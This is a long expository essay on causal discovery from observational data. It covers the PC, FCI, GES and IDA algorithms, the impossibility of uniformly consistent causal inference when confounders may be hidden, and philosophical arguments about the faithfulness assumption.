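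The argument applies to any family of distributions that has consistent tests of conditional independence, not just to Gaussian data. The result is pointwise because the proof fixes the partial correlations before letting n grow.

In our example, with 1,000 observations and α = 0.001, PC has at most about a 0.3 percent chance of making any mistake. Three of its 17 tests concern true independences, each with a 0.1 percent chance of error, and the tests will almost never miss a dependence.

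With 100 observations and α = 0.01, the test misses the correlation of 0.3 between X1 and X4 about 32 percent of the time. When it does, PC removes the line between X1 and X4 without holding any variable fixed, and so treats X3 as a collider. If the other tests are correct, PC then draws an arrow from X4 to X3, the reverse of the true direction, and the researcher wrongly concludes that X3 has no effect on X4.

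Errors like this can also contradict each other, with one trio implying an arrow from X2 to X3 and another implying the reverse. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) describes an implementation in which the later decision overwrites the earlier one, so the result depends on the order of the variables. The chance of such conflicts also goes to zero as the sample grows.

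### When common causes may be missing from the data

SGS and PC both assume there are no unmeasured confounders. Without that assumption, a line that remains after every test may mean only that a hidden variable causes the variables at both ends. The FCI ("fast causal inference") algorithm allows for this by marking the two ends of each line separately. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end. A plain tail means that it does, directly or through other variables, and a circle means that the independences don't determine whether it does. The diagram, called a partial ancestral graph, represents every causal graph, with any number of hidden variables, that entails the same independences among the measured variables. FCI also has to try more sets than PC, because when there are hidden variables, the set that makes two variables independent may have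 to include variables that are neighbours of neither.

Robins and colleagues give an example with three variables, X, Y and Z, which occur in that order. The only independence is between X and Z given Y, so FCI removes the line between X and Z. Y comes after X and so cannot cause it, which puts an arrowhead at Y on the line between X and Y. The X end keeps its circle, because X might cause Y or a hidden variable might cause both. Because X and Z are independent given Y, Y is not a collider, so the line between Y and Z cannot also have an arrowhead at Y. It must have a tail there, which means that Y causes Z.

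Without the time order, FCI would leave a circle at both ends of every edge. The conclusion requires an arrowhead at Y, which here comes from background knowledge. In the four-variable graph, the arrowheads at X3 come from the data, because X1 and X2 are independent and X3 is a collider between them. So FCI finds that X3 causes X4 without using the time order or assuming that the researcher has measured every common cause.

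Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, call the four-variable graph a Y structure. Even if hidden variables are added, X3 is an unconfounded cause of X4 in every graph with the same independences. Hidden common causes could still account for the arrows from X1 and X2 into X3, so all the researcher learns about those relationships is that X3 causes neither X1 nor X2.

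The size of the effect can also be learned. Robins and colleagues state that, given faithfulness, there are pointwise consistent tests of the effect of X3 on X4 that use all four variables, regardless of the number of hidden variables. No such test can use only X3 and X4. A researcher interested only in X3 and X4 therefore has a reason to measure X1 and X2 too, even though there is no need to adjust for either.

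### Scoring whole graphs

A single wrong test can make PC delete a line or reverse an arrow even if the resulting graph fits the rest of the data badly. Score-based methods judge each graph as a whole. The most common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In the form where higher is better, it equals

log-likelihood − (k/2) ln n

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data with its best-fitting coefficients, and k is the number of coefficients and other free parameters.

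Mani and colleagues base their proofs on two properties of such scores. In the limit, a graph that can represent the population distribution scores better than one that cannot, and among graphs that can represent it, the one with fewer parameters scores better. In our example with 1,000 observations, leaving out the arrow from X3 to X4 lowers the log-likelihood by about 144 points and reduces the penalty by only 3.5. The loss in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n and the penalty only with ln n, so the gap widens as n increases.

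The rival graph, in which X4 causes X3, can represent the distribution perfectly, but it has five arrows instead of three. In a sample, its two extra coefficients fit some of the noise, which improves the fit by about one point on average, but the penalty for them is 6.9 points. The chance that the rival still scores better is about 1/n, or one in a thousand. Faithfulness guarantees that any other graph able to represent the distribution has more parameters than the true one, unless the two are equivalent.

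The graph with the best BIC score is a pointwise consistent estimate of the true equivalence class, but it is hard to find because the number of possible graphs grows so quickly. Four variables allow 543 graphs, ten allow more than 10¹⁸, and exact searches are feasible only up to about 30 variables.

Greedy equivalence search (GES), which Meek proposed in 1997, avoids searching them all. It moves between equivalence classes rather than individual graphs, starting with no arrows and repeatedly making the single addition that improves the score most. When no addition helps, it repeatedly makes the best single deletion until no deletion helps. In our example with 1,000 observations, it would typically first join X3 to X1 or X2, gaining about 223 points of log-likelihood. It would then join X3 to its other cause, making X3 a collider and gaining about 413 points, and finally add the arrow from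 X3 to X4.

A greedy search can get stuck on a wrong model. A consistent score guarantees that no single step improves on the right model, but the same may be true of wrong models (Chickering and Meek 2002). *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* (Chickering 2002) proved that GES doesn't get stuck in the limit of large samples. In that limit, the first phase ends only when the graph can represent the distribution, because until then adding some arrow would improve the fit. The graph may then have too many arrows. Chickering proved Meek's conjecture that the true graph can be turned into any such larger graph by adding arrows one at a time and reversing some in ways that leave the independences unchanged, with every graph along the way still entailing all the independences that the larger one entails. These steps can be undone in reverse order, so the second phase can always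 delete an arrow without worsening the fit until it reaches the true graph's equivalence class.

GES is therefore pointwise consistent, but the proof assumes no unmeasured confounders and covers only distributions from curved exponential families. Less is known about score-based methods outside such settings, according to *Greedy equivalence search for nonparametric graphical models* (2024).

### From a class of graphs to a set of effects

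The four-variable example is unusually favourable because only one graph fits. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses a less favourable one, the chain X → Y → W with Gaussian errors. If its coefficients are 0.8 and 0.5, raising X by one unit raises W by 0.4. But two other graphs fit the data equally well, and in both of them X has no effect on W, so the data can only narrow the effect to 0.4 or 0.

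Maathuis and colleagues turned this idea into a general method called IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"). They had data on the activity of nearly all the genes of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* and on its production of riboflavin (vitamin B2). They wanted to know which genes would change production if switched off, so that biologists could test the most promising ones.

IDA uses PC to estimate the equivalence class. For each graph in the class, it then regresses the outcome on the variable of interest and that variable's direct causes in that graph. The coefficient on the variable of interest is its effect in that graph. If the outcome is one of the direct causes, the effect is zero.

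Adjusting for every measured variable instead would give the wrong answer. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, X2 causes X1 and X3 with coefficients of 0.8, and Y = −X1 + 2·X2 − X3 + error. A regression of Y on all three variables gives X2 the largest coefficient, 2. But an intervention that raises X2 by one unit also raises X1 and X3 by 0.8 each, so Y rises by only 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest effect of the three in magnitude.

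Listing every graph becomes infeasible beyond about ten variables, but estimating a variable's effect requires knowing only its direct causes from the graph. Suppose undirected lines connect X3—X2—X1—X4, and the other arrows, including those to the outcome, are known. The three lines can be directed in eight ways, four of which create no new collider. In these four graphs, X1 has no direct cause once, only X2 twice, and only X4 once, so three regressions cover all the possibilities.

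Maathuis and colleagues prove that a local check is enough in general. If making some of a variable's undirected neighbours its causes creates no new collider at that variable, then some graph in the class has exactly those causes. The shortcut finds every possible effect but not how many graphs support each one, and that count can be informative. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives an example in which a single set of direct causes occurs in six of the ten graphs. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) shows that the shortcut can also produce too many values in samples. In Ni's chain, for example, the effect of Y on W is 0.5 whether or not one adjusts for X, but the two regressions will give slightly different estimates.

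A set of possible effects can still be useful. If every value in it is positive, the effect is positive. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect, and Maathuis and colleagues use it to rank genes. The bound is zero if any graph in the class gives an effect of zero, as happens for the effect of X on W in Ni's chain. Maathuis and colleagues also prove that the estimated set converges on the true one as the sample grows. The result holds even with far more variables than observations, as long as the graph is sparse and the non-zero partial correlations do not shrink too quickly.

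### A guarantee that any procedure can have

Harald Kugler, Leonard Henckel and Sebastian Weichwald argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that a proof of pointwise consistency should count for little in an algorithm's favour, because it is so easy to obtain. Any procedure that proposes a graph can be made pointwise consistent by also running GES on the same data, comparing the two graphs' BIC scores, and returning the graph that scores better.

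The combination is pointwise consistent whatever the first procedure does, even if it draws its graph at random. As the sample grows, GES returns the true equivalence class with probability approaching 1. There are only finitely many other classes, so the probability that the true one scores higher than all of them also approaches 1.

Carnap complained that a method can converge and still behave terribly in the short run. This construction is less open to that complaint, since its output scores at least as well as that of GES on every sample. Kugler and his co-authors recommend it. They think the wish for a consistency proof has kept designers too close to GES. Their example is XGES, a 2024 algorithm meant to escape the local optima where GES gets stuck. It kept the phases of adding and deleting arrows so that the old proof would still apply. Other programs, such as BOSS and FLOP, search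 more freely and do substantially better than GES. Running GES alongside them would guarantee consistency with little extra computation.

The guarantee excludes some methods, including PC with a constant 5 percent significance level, but it cannot help a researcher choose between two algorithms if either could acquire it this way. When the sample is limited, a better score also doesn't always mean a better graph. In simulations with 50 variables and 1,000 observations, Kugler and his co-authors found that FLOP's accuracy fell rapidly as they added arrows, partly because the true graph no longer had the best BIC score when it was dense. In those cases, neither a more thorough search nor running GES alongside FLOP would have helped.

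## Why can no sample size guarantee the answer?

The proof that the PC algorithm converges starts with one true distribution and then lets the sample grow. Robins and colleagues instead fixed the sample size first, then looked for a distribution on which the method would fail at that size. They could always find one, whatever the method, unless the researcher had measured the confounders.

### A large effect that barely shows

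Take the smoking model again, with X for smoking, Y for disease and an unmeasured confounder Z:

X = aZ + error, Y = bX + cZ + error

With a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, people with a high value of Z smoke more but are otherwise less prone to disease. The correlation between smoking and disease, b + ac, is exactly zero when b = 0.72, and faithfulness excludes that case.

Faithfulness allows b = 0.73. This graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it entails no independences. The population has none either when b = 0.73, because all the correlations and partial correlations among X, Y and Z differ from zero. But the correlation between smoking and disease is only 0.01, and detecting a small correlation r with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level takes about 7.85/r² observations, the same formula as for a normal mean.

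| Effect of smoking (b) | Correlation of smoking and disease | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.01 | 78,500 |
| 0.721 | 0.001 | 7.85 million |
| 0.7201 | 0.0001 | 785 million |

With b = 0.73, a researcher studying 1,000 people would find no significant correlation between smoking and disease about 94 percent of the time. A researcher who relied on faithfulness would conclude that smoking has no effect on disease. Their partial correlation given Z is about 0.32, so a researcher who had also measured Z would need only 75 people to detect it.

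At ordinary sample sizes, even an approximate cancellation can hide an effect. With 1,000 people, a correlation must be about 0.09 for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. So with this confounder, any effect between 0.63 and 0.81 has at least a one in five chance of being missed. A larger sample narrows that range around 0.72 but never eliminates it.

The same thing can happen without linear equations. Robins and colleagues use yes-or-no variables in their proof. In a version of their example, 50 out of 100 people smoke, and half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers have the disease, so the data show no association. Suppose that the 25 healthy smokers are immune because of a hidden trait that nobody else has. Among people without the trait, all 25 smokers are ill, compared with 25 of the 50 non-smokers. If everybody smoked, all 75 people without the trait would be ill, and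 if nobody smoked, half of them would be. Smoking therefore doubles the rate of disease in the whole group, from 37.5 to 75 percent. Smoking and disease are exactly independent here, so the model is unfaithful, but a tiny change to the proportions makes it faithful and leaves the effect almost as large.

### The proof

The proof compares two models by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. One such event is that a test accepts the hypothesis of zero effect on a sample of size n. If the models' distributions over samples of that size are 0.05 apart, any test's chance of accepting differs by at most 5 percentage points between the models.

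For every sample size, we can find two faithful models that are this close but have very different effects. In the harmless model, smoking and disease are independent and smoking has no effect. In the harmful model, a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72 + 0.1/√n, which makes the correlation 0.1/√n. For 10,000 people, b is 0.721, and for a million it is 0.7201.

Zhang and Spirtes bound the distance using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence the data give on average for one distribution over another. For a small correlation r, each observation contributes about r²/2, and the contributions of independent observations add up. Here r² = 0.01/n, so the total is about n × 0.01/(2n) = 0.005. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, or about √0.0025 = 0.05.

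Suppose a test accepts zero effect at least 95 percent of the time in the harmless model. It must then accept zero effect at least 90 percent of the time in the harmful model, where that answer is wrong by more than 0.72. We can bring the two models as close together as we like by replacing 0.1 with a smaller number. So if the test's chance of accepting zero effect in the harmless model approaches 1, its worst-case chance of a false acceptance also approaches 1.

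The test could avoid this mistake by never accepting zero effect. To be non-trivial, it would then have to reject zero effect for some distribution, with a probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. But for any table of smoking and disease, a hidden variable with one value for each cell can produce the same table without any effect of smoking. The test would reject zero effect just as often in that case, and would be wrong. A test that avoids both mistakes can therefore only return "no conclusion".

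This doesn't contradict the proofs of pointwise consistency. In any one harmful model the correlation is fixed, and a large enough sample will reveal it, but the model in which the test fails changes with the sample size n.

The proof also needs the harmful model to be faithful, which can always be arranged. In a linear model, each partial correlation is zero only if the structural coefficients satisfy a polynomial equation. If the graph does not entail the independence, the solutions form a surface with no volume, as b = −ac does among the possible values of a, b and c. Defenders of faithfulness often cite this lack of volume, but it also means that there are faithful models arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) likewise notes that exact unfaithfulness is exceptional but many distributions are close to it.

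Ni describes the same difficulty for methods that rely on other assumptions. Some methods use non-Gaussian errors to find the direction of an arrow, but the errors can be arbitrarily close to Gaussian. Others use curved relationships, which can be arbitrarily close to straight lines. In both cases the full distribution identifies the graph, but the available sample may contain almost no information about it.

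### Which conclusions lose their guarantee

Robins and colleagues prove separate theorems for several situations. All the theorems use the Markov assumption and require every combination of a variable's direct causes to have positive probability. The negative results hold even if we also assume faithfulness. For each conclusion a researcher might want to draw, the table shows whether some test can reach it with each kind of guarantee.

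| Situation | Conclusion | Pointwise guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time order known, confounder measured | X affects Y, or does not | yes | yes |
| Time order known, confounder unmeasured | X does not affect Y | yes | no |
| Time order known, confounder unmeasured | X affects Y | no | no |
| Third variable added, confounders unmeasured | Y affects Z | yes | no |
| Time order unknown, no unmeasured confounders | X3 affects X4 | yes | no |

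When the researcher has measured the confounder, the effect depends only on the distribution of measured variables. It is the difference in disease rates between smokers and non-smokers with the same value of Z, averaged over the population. (The theorem assumes that Z takes finitely many values, and the guarantee can fail if it takes very many.)

When the confounder is unmeasured, a pointwise consistent test can accept a hypothesised effect of zero but can never accept a non-zero effect such as 0.3, because data that fit 0.3 also fit other values. Robins and colleagues go further and say that no non-trivial pointwise consistent test of a non-zero value exists. That is not quite right under their own definitions, since a test can sometimes reject such a value. For example, if smoking and disease are independent, faithfulness implies that the effect is not 0.3.

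Adding a third variable makes it possible to reach a positive conclusion, as in the earlier example where Y had to be a cause of Z despite the possible hidden confounders R and S. Suppose that the true model is X → Y → Z with coefficients 0.5 and 0.4. The correlations are then 0.5 between X and Y, 0.4 between Y and Z, and 0.2 between X and Z. The following model has the same correlations, but Y has no effect on Z:

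X = 0.4·S + error, Y = 0.5·X + 0.5·R + error, Z = 0.5·S + 0.6·R + error

This model is unfaithful because X and Z are independent given Y only through a cancellation. If we raise the first coefficient from 0.4 to 0.41, the model becomes faithful, and the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is about 0.005. Detecting that correlation takes about 350,000 observations. With a coefficient of 0.401, it takes about 35 million. With fewer observations than needed, a researcher would usually conclude that Y has an effect of about 0.4 on Z when it has none.

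### Unknown time order

Measuring every confounder is not enough if the time order is unknown. Robins and colleagues show this with the four-variable graph in which X3 causes X4. The unfaithful alternative, in which X4 causes X3, has the same correlations when the arrows from X1 and X2 to X4 each have a coefficient of 0.3.

Suppose these two coefficients are 0.301 instead, and the rival's other coefficients change slightly so that X3 keeps the same correlations with the other variables. The rival is now faithful. The partial correlations of X1 with X4 and of X2 with X4, given X3, are both about 0.0014, and detecting either one takes about 3.8 million observations. Yet X3 has an effect of 0.5 on X4 in the original graph and none in the rival. Even with no hidden variables, no sample size is enough for every case.

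The theorem about time order covers only non-zero effects. With only two variables and no confounders, a large effect of one on the other always produces a large correlation. If a test finds almost no correlation, researchers can therefore safely conclude that any effect is small. But they cannot conclude from a correlation that the first variable affects the second, because the second might affect the first instead.

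### Measuring more variables

Researchers who suspect a hidden confounder often collect more variables. This can help with pointwise consistency, as measuring X1 and X2 does in the four-variable graph. Robins and colleagues asked whether some larger set of measurements could also make a uniform guarantee possible.

They proved that no sample size can guarantee the answer, at least in linear Gaussian models. Take any distribution of the measured variables and any two of them, B and C. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, in which B comes first and C second, can reproduce all the correlations. Suppose this requires a coefficient of 0.2 on the arrow from B to C. We can replace it with 0.5 if we also add a hidden common cause of B and C that contributes −0.3. The correlations among the measured variables depend only on the sum of the coefficient and the hidden cause's contribution,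 just as the correlation between smoking and disease depends only on b + ac. The other measured variables therefore don't help separate the effect from the confounding.

The resulting model may be unfaithful, but there is always a faithful one with the same effect and almost the same correlations. Because such a model exists for any effect, a uniformly consistent test can neither accept nor reject any value of the effect. The theorem allows every possible graph, including those with hidden confounders, so it does not apply if the researcher knows from another source that B and C have no hidden common cause.

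### Confidence intervals

Robins and colleagues show that if hidden confounders are possible, no confidence procedure can both keep its stated level in the worst case and eventually exclude false values. Reporting a wide but honest interval instead of a definite answer therefore fails too. There is also no uniformly consistent estimator.

In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) calculates a minimum average length for the interval. Suppose an interval must contain the true effect at least 95 percent of the time in both the harmless and the harmful smoking models. In the harmless model, where the true effect is zero, it misses zero at most 5 percent of the time. In the harmful model, it misses the true effect of about 0.72 at most 5 percent of the time. The probability of any sample event differs by at most 0.05 between the models, so the interval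 misses 0.72 at most 10 percent of the time in the harmless model. It therefore contains both values at least 85 percent of the time in that model. An interval that contains two numbers contains everything between them, so its average length there is at least 0.85 × 0.72, or about 0.61, for every sample size.

The true minimum is even larger, because a confounder can hide an effect of any size. For example, with b = 5, c = 5.05 and a of about −0.99, smoking and disease are again almost uncorrelated, and the same calculation gives an average length of at least 4.25. *Causal Inference*, a set of undated lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon's statistics department, therefore gives the whole real line as the only valid interval when there may be unmeasured confounders. The notes also have a section headed "Causal Discovery Is Impossible". That claim is stronger than the theorems, which leave the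 proofs of pointwise consistency intact, and it follows only if we insist on a uniform guarantee.

The result for intervals is less negative when there are no hidden variables. Zhao considers linear Gaussian models of this kind, in which the researcher knows which pairs of variables might be joined by an arrow but not the direction of every arrow. In the simplest example, X affects Y, and a third variable Z either confounds this effect or mediates it (X affects Z, which affects Y). If the arrow between X and Z and the arrow from Z to Y each have a coefficient of 0.6, the effect of X on Y is larger by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when Z is a mediator than when it is a confounder.

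A fourth variable, W, which is known to cause X, can show whether Z causes X or X causes Z. If Z causes X, then X is a collider, so W and Z are independent. If X causes Z, then W and Z are dependent. But if the arrow from W to X has a coefficient of only 0.01, the correlation between W and Z is at most 0.006, and detecting it takes about 218,000 observations. With fewer observations, a valid interval has to cover both possible effects. Zhao calls this kind of weak arrow "malignant".

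A weak arrow between X and Z is "benign" because the difference between the two possible effects approaches zero as the arrow's coefficient does, so it matters less which graph is right. Valid intervals can then shrink at the usual rate. But picking the graph that fits better and reporting its ordinary 95 percent interval is still unsafe. For one set of coefficients, Zhao finds that the worst-case coverage in large samples is at most 89 percent under one selection rule and at most 73 percent under another.

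Zhao also shows that the researcher can report a set instead of a single interval. In the example with W, the set would be one short interval around the effect if Z is a confounder and another around the effect if Z is a mediator. The set contains the true effect at least 95 percent of the time, and its total length shrinks as the sample grows. This works because there are a finite number of candidate graphs, each with its own estimate. With a hidden confounder of unknown strength, every effect is a candidate, and the set is no better than the single interval.

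### Associations, scores and priors

Tests of association escape the impossibility result. Robins and colleagues note that there are uniformly consistent tests for the difference in disease rates between smokers and non-smokers, and for the odds ratio. Both are functions of the distribution of the measured variables alone. If the correlation is 0.01 and a test finds none, it is off by 0.01 as a test of association. As a test of the effect, it may be off by 0.73. (In a randomised experiment the association equals the effect, so the guarantee carries over.)

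The proof also covers methods that score whole graphs, because it assumes nothing about how a test reaches its answer. Robins and colleagues explicitly include methods based on BIC and on AIC, a similar score with a different penalty. In the smoking model, a correlation of 0.01 adds only about 0.00005 to the log-likelihood for each observation, so a graph in which smoking and disease are unconnected will usually have the better BIC score until the sample reaches about 117,000 people. With a correlation of 0.001, the sample must reach about 16.6 million. Stepwise regression and other procedures that drop variables with small estimated effects have the same weakness.

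Bayesian methods, which give a probability for each graph rather than a single answer, seem better suited to this problem. They start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the graphs and to the coefficients within each graph. An effect can go undetected in n observations only if b + ac is within roughly 1/√n of zero. If the prior is smooth and stays fixed as the sample grows, the prior probability of such a near-cancellation shrinks. If smoking and disease really are independent, the posterior probability that smoking has an effect then goes to zero as n grows.

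At any given sample size, though, the answer depends on how plausible it was beforehand that there is no confounding. Suppose a Bayesian compares two hypotheses about smoking and disease. One is that smoking and disease are entirely unconnected. The other is that they have a hidden confounder and every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. If a sample of 10,000 people shows a correlation of exactly zero, the odds that they are unconnected rise by a factor of about 80. Someone who thought "unconnected" was 50 percent likely ends at about 99 percent, but someone who began at 1 percent ends at about 45 percent and must still take seriously the possibility that a confounder is hiding an effect. Zero correlation in a sample of a million raises the odds by a factor of about 800, which still leaves someone who began at 0.1 percent at about 45 percent.

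Robins and Wasserman turned this into a general result by letting the prior probability of no confounding shrink as the sample grows. This represents a prior that is small compared with the amount of data, though nobody's prior really changes with the sample size. If the probability shrinks faster than 1/√n, the odds that smoking has an effect approach neither zero nor infinity, so the Bayesian test never reaches a decision. With a fixed prior, the test does converge. Which prior is more reasonable depends on what the researcher knows about the subject.

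## Is there good reason to assume that causes do not cancel out?

If hidden confounders are possible, the discovery procedures need faithfulness even for their pointwise guarantees. Without it, as Robins and colleagues note, an exact cancellation could always explain why smoking and disease are independent. Philosophers generally regard faithfulness as more questionable than the Markov assumption.

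Assuming that causes do not cancel out, known as faithfulness, rules out most patterns of conditional independence. Distributions over four variables can show 18,300 different sets of conditional independences, and causal graphs with four variables can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them. Robins and colleagues concentrate on graphs anyway, partly because a graph explains how a mechanism could generate the data and partly because fields such as econometrics have long used such models. Neither reason is evidence that real populations are faithful to a graph.

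### Drawing the coefficients at random

The best-known defence of this assumption is that an exact cancellation would be a very unlikely coincidence. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993) describe a linear model in which A affects D along two paths, one through B and one through C. If the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.6 on one path and 0.5 and −0.6 on the other, the paths contribute 0.3 and −0.3, so A and D are independent. A slight change to any of the four coefficients would make them dependent. They proved that in linear Gaussian models the parameter values that produce such cancellations, called unfaithful, have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning they take up no volume among all the possible values.

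Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the same for discrete variables, where the parameters are the entries in the conditional probability tables. As in linear models, each independence that the graph does not entail holds only if the parameters solve a polynomial equation, and the solutions have zero volume. There are finitely many such independences, so their solutions combined also have zero volume. If the parameters were drawn from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of an unfaithful result would therefore be zero. This also means that every graph has some faithful distributions, which nobody had shown before for discrete variables.

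The theorems cover only exact cancellation. Suppose we draw the effect of smoking uniformly at random between 0 and 1, with the same confounder as before. The chance that it is exactly 0.72 is zero, but there is an 18 percent chance that it falls between 0.63 and 0.81, where a study of 1,000 people may well miss the effect. Near-cancellations may be more or less common in larger graphs. Meek recognized this limit of the theorems in 1995 and suggested that the interesting problems in learning from data, rather than from a known population distribution, concern near violations of faithfulness.

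The idea that parameters are drawn at random is also open to doubt. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to fractions. Fractions have measure zero among the real numbers, so a real number drawn at random is almost certainly not one. Yet we come across fractions constantly, because we don't get our numbers by drawing them at random. Whether we should expect to find unfaithful systems likewise depends on how systems get their coefficients and which systems scientists choose to study.

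### Models without a fixed form

Both theorems need a finite list of parameters. If the equations can take any form, no finite list is enough, and the resulting infinite-dimensional space has no standard measure of volume. In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) therefore use a measure of the distance between distributions, total variation distance, instead of volume. They prove that among all distributions that satisfy the Markov assumption for a given graph, the faithful ones form a dense and open set. The set is dense because there are faithful distributions as close as we like to any unfaithful one, and open because a faithful distribution stays faithful after any small enough change.

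The proof of density mixes an unfaithful model with a faithful one for the same graph, giving the faithful one a weight of λ. For an extra independence to hold in the mixture, a polynomial in λ must equal zero. The polynomial is not zero everywhere, because the faithful model lacks that independence, so it has only finitely many roots. For any small enough positive λ, the mixture therefore has none of the extra independences and is still very close to the unfaithful model. A version of the result also holds when some variables are hidden.

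This extends the defence well beyond linear and discrete models, but a dense and open set can have low probability. For example, one can put an open interval around every fraction between 0 and 1 and make the intervals so short that their lengths add up to less than 0.01. Together the intervals form a dense and open set, but a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 falls outside it at least 99 percent of the time. Boeken and colleagues make the same point with a different set and warn that the topological and probabilistic notions of "typical" can conflict.

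Density also helps the critics, because the proof that uniform consistency is impossible depends on it.

### Independences that survive a change

Pearl's defence is about what happens when the coefficients change. In the definition that Andersen quotes from Pearl's work, a distribution is stable if all of its independences would persist whatever values the parameters took. (Andersen treats this as stronger than faithfulness, but the independences that persist for all parameter values are simply those the graph entails, so the two conditions pick out the same distributions.)

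Suppose the effects in the smoking model cancel exactly in one town, where a = 0.9. If a is 0.85 in the next town and nothing else differs, the correlation between smoking and disease there is 0.72 − 0.68 = 0.04, which a study of about 4,900 people would usually detect. If smoking did not affect disease and no confounder affected both, the correlation would be zero in both towns.

An independence that recurs in several populations with different coefficients is better evidence for a missing arrow than one found in a single population. Researchers with data from only one population can't make this comparison, and the reasoning holds only if the coefficients vary separately, so that a change in one does not bring about a compensating change in another.

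### What researchers already do

Robins and colleagues defend faithfulness on more practical grounds, arguing that many researchers already assume it without naming it. Researchers often choose variables for an observational study by regressing the outcome on all the candidates and dropping those with small coefficients. In a linear Gaussian model, a candidate's coefficient is zero exactly when the candidate is independent of the outcome given the others. Anyone who drops a candidate on the grounds that it has no causal effect is therefore inferring the absence of an effect from a conditional independence.

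In practice these researchers assume even more than faithfulness, since they drop variables with small or insignificant coefficients, not just those with coefficients of exactly zero. Zhang and Spirtes suggest, as a charitable reading, that social scientists who do this assume a small correlation means a small effect.

This is an effective reply to a critic who uses stepwise regression, but it gives no reason to believe the assumption. A critic could just as well conclude that researchers should stop dropping variables this way.

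Other defenders treat faithfulness as a rule of method. Zhang and Spirtes (2016), in *The three faces of faithfulness*, distinguish three benefits of the assumption. It reduces the number of graphs that fit a given distribution, allows faster algorithms to be reliable, and lets those algorithms reach the right answer with smaller samples. These are reasons to want the assumption to be true, but a researcher still needs to know whether it is true of the system under study.

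### Thermostats, policies and sea slugs

Some people make causes cancel on purpose. The philosopher Weinberger writes that Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover argued that faithfulness will probably fail where a policymaker is trying to make two paths cancel. A central bank, for example, might raise interest rates whenever it foresees a shock that would push up prices. The better it does this, the weaker the correlation between the shocks and inflation.

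A thermostat can cancel out the effect of an open window on a room's temperature. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the open window causes the thermostat to turn up the heating. Suppose that opening the window lowers the temperature by 4 degrees but also leads the thermostat to add 2 kilowatts of heating, and that each kilowatt raises the temperature by 2 degrees. The net effect is −4 + 2 × 2 = 0, so the window and the temperature are uncorrelated.

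Suppose also that the heating varies for other reasons, such as a timer, so that it is correlated with both the window and the temperature. PC would remove the line between window and temperature without holding anything fixed. It would then treat the heating as a collider and draw arrows into it from both the window and the temperature. A researcher who trusted this graph would conclude that turning up the heating does not warm the room, and more data would make PC more likely to produce this mistake.

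Even an imperfect thermostat can make the effect of opening the window hard to detect. If it adds 1.95 kilowatts instead of 2, opening the window cools the room by a net 0.1 degrees. If the window is open half the time and the temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree, detecting this difference takes about 3,140 independent readings.

Zhang and Spirtes also discuss a thermostat, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008). Andersen thinks their discussion makes violations look peculiar to artificial devices, when living things are full of mechanisms that hold some quantity steady. Sea slugs in estuaries, for example, must survive large swings in the water's saltiness. Their cells regulate their salt and water content, the animals can seal off their outer covering, and two kinds of pump in their muscle cells move ions. Andersen argues that these mechanisms make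 the slugs' internal salinity independent of external salinity across the range they normally encounter, even though external salinity affects it in several ways.

Natural selection could explain the balance. Even if the coefficients of these mechanisms were once spread evenly over all possible values, the animals with badly matched ones would have died and left few offspring. The survivors' coefficients would be concentrated around the values that cancel, so the smooth, even distribution that the measure-zero argument assumes would describe them poorly. Because the mechanisms compensate over a range of salinities, the independence would also persist under many of the changes that Pearl's argument relies on to expose a coincidence.

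The biological evidence does not fit the argument neatly. Andersen quotes a passage from a study of these animals in which the concentrations of sodium and potassium in the muscle cells both fall in dilute water and rise in salty water. This suggests partial compensation, at least for those two quantities. Andersen's answer is that a system that only appears to violate faithfulness, because of how scientists measure it, misleads them just as much as one that really does.

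Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, replies that selection makes exact cancellation probable only in a homogeneous population, and that the populations biologists and social scientists study are usually not homogeneous. Suppose, for example, that among many houses like the one above, half have thermostats that add 1.95 kilowatts when a window opens and half have thermostats that add 2.03. Opening a window then cools the first group by 0.1 degrees and warms the second by 0.06, for an average change of −0.02 degrees. For the average to be exactly zero, the errors in the two groups would have to offset each other.

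This is a good defence of the literal assumption, and therefore of pointwise consistency, but it does little to help a researcher with a limited sample. The correlation between window and temperature across all the houses is about −0.01, and detecting it takes about 78,500 readings. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that nonlinear dynamical systems also produce such near-independence, and that near-independence can cause the same difficulties in finite samples as an exact violation.

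### Copies and switches

Faithfulness can also fail when no effects cancel out. Suppose that temperature affects ice cream sales, and that a data set records temperature twice, with a Fahrenheit column computed from the Celsius column. Given either figure, the other is fixed and so is independent of sales. A search that used both independences would remove the lines between sales and each temperature column, and its result would wrongly show no effect of temperature on sales.

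The measure-zero theorem for linear Gaussian models doesn't cover this case, because it requires every variable to have some random error of its own. Boeken and colleagues mention a modified version of d-separation that accounts for deterministic relations, but to use it the researcher has to know which relations are deterministic. That is easy with two temperature columns, where deleting one solves the problem, but harder when one variable is an exact function of several others.

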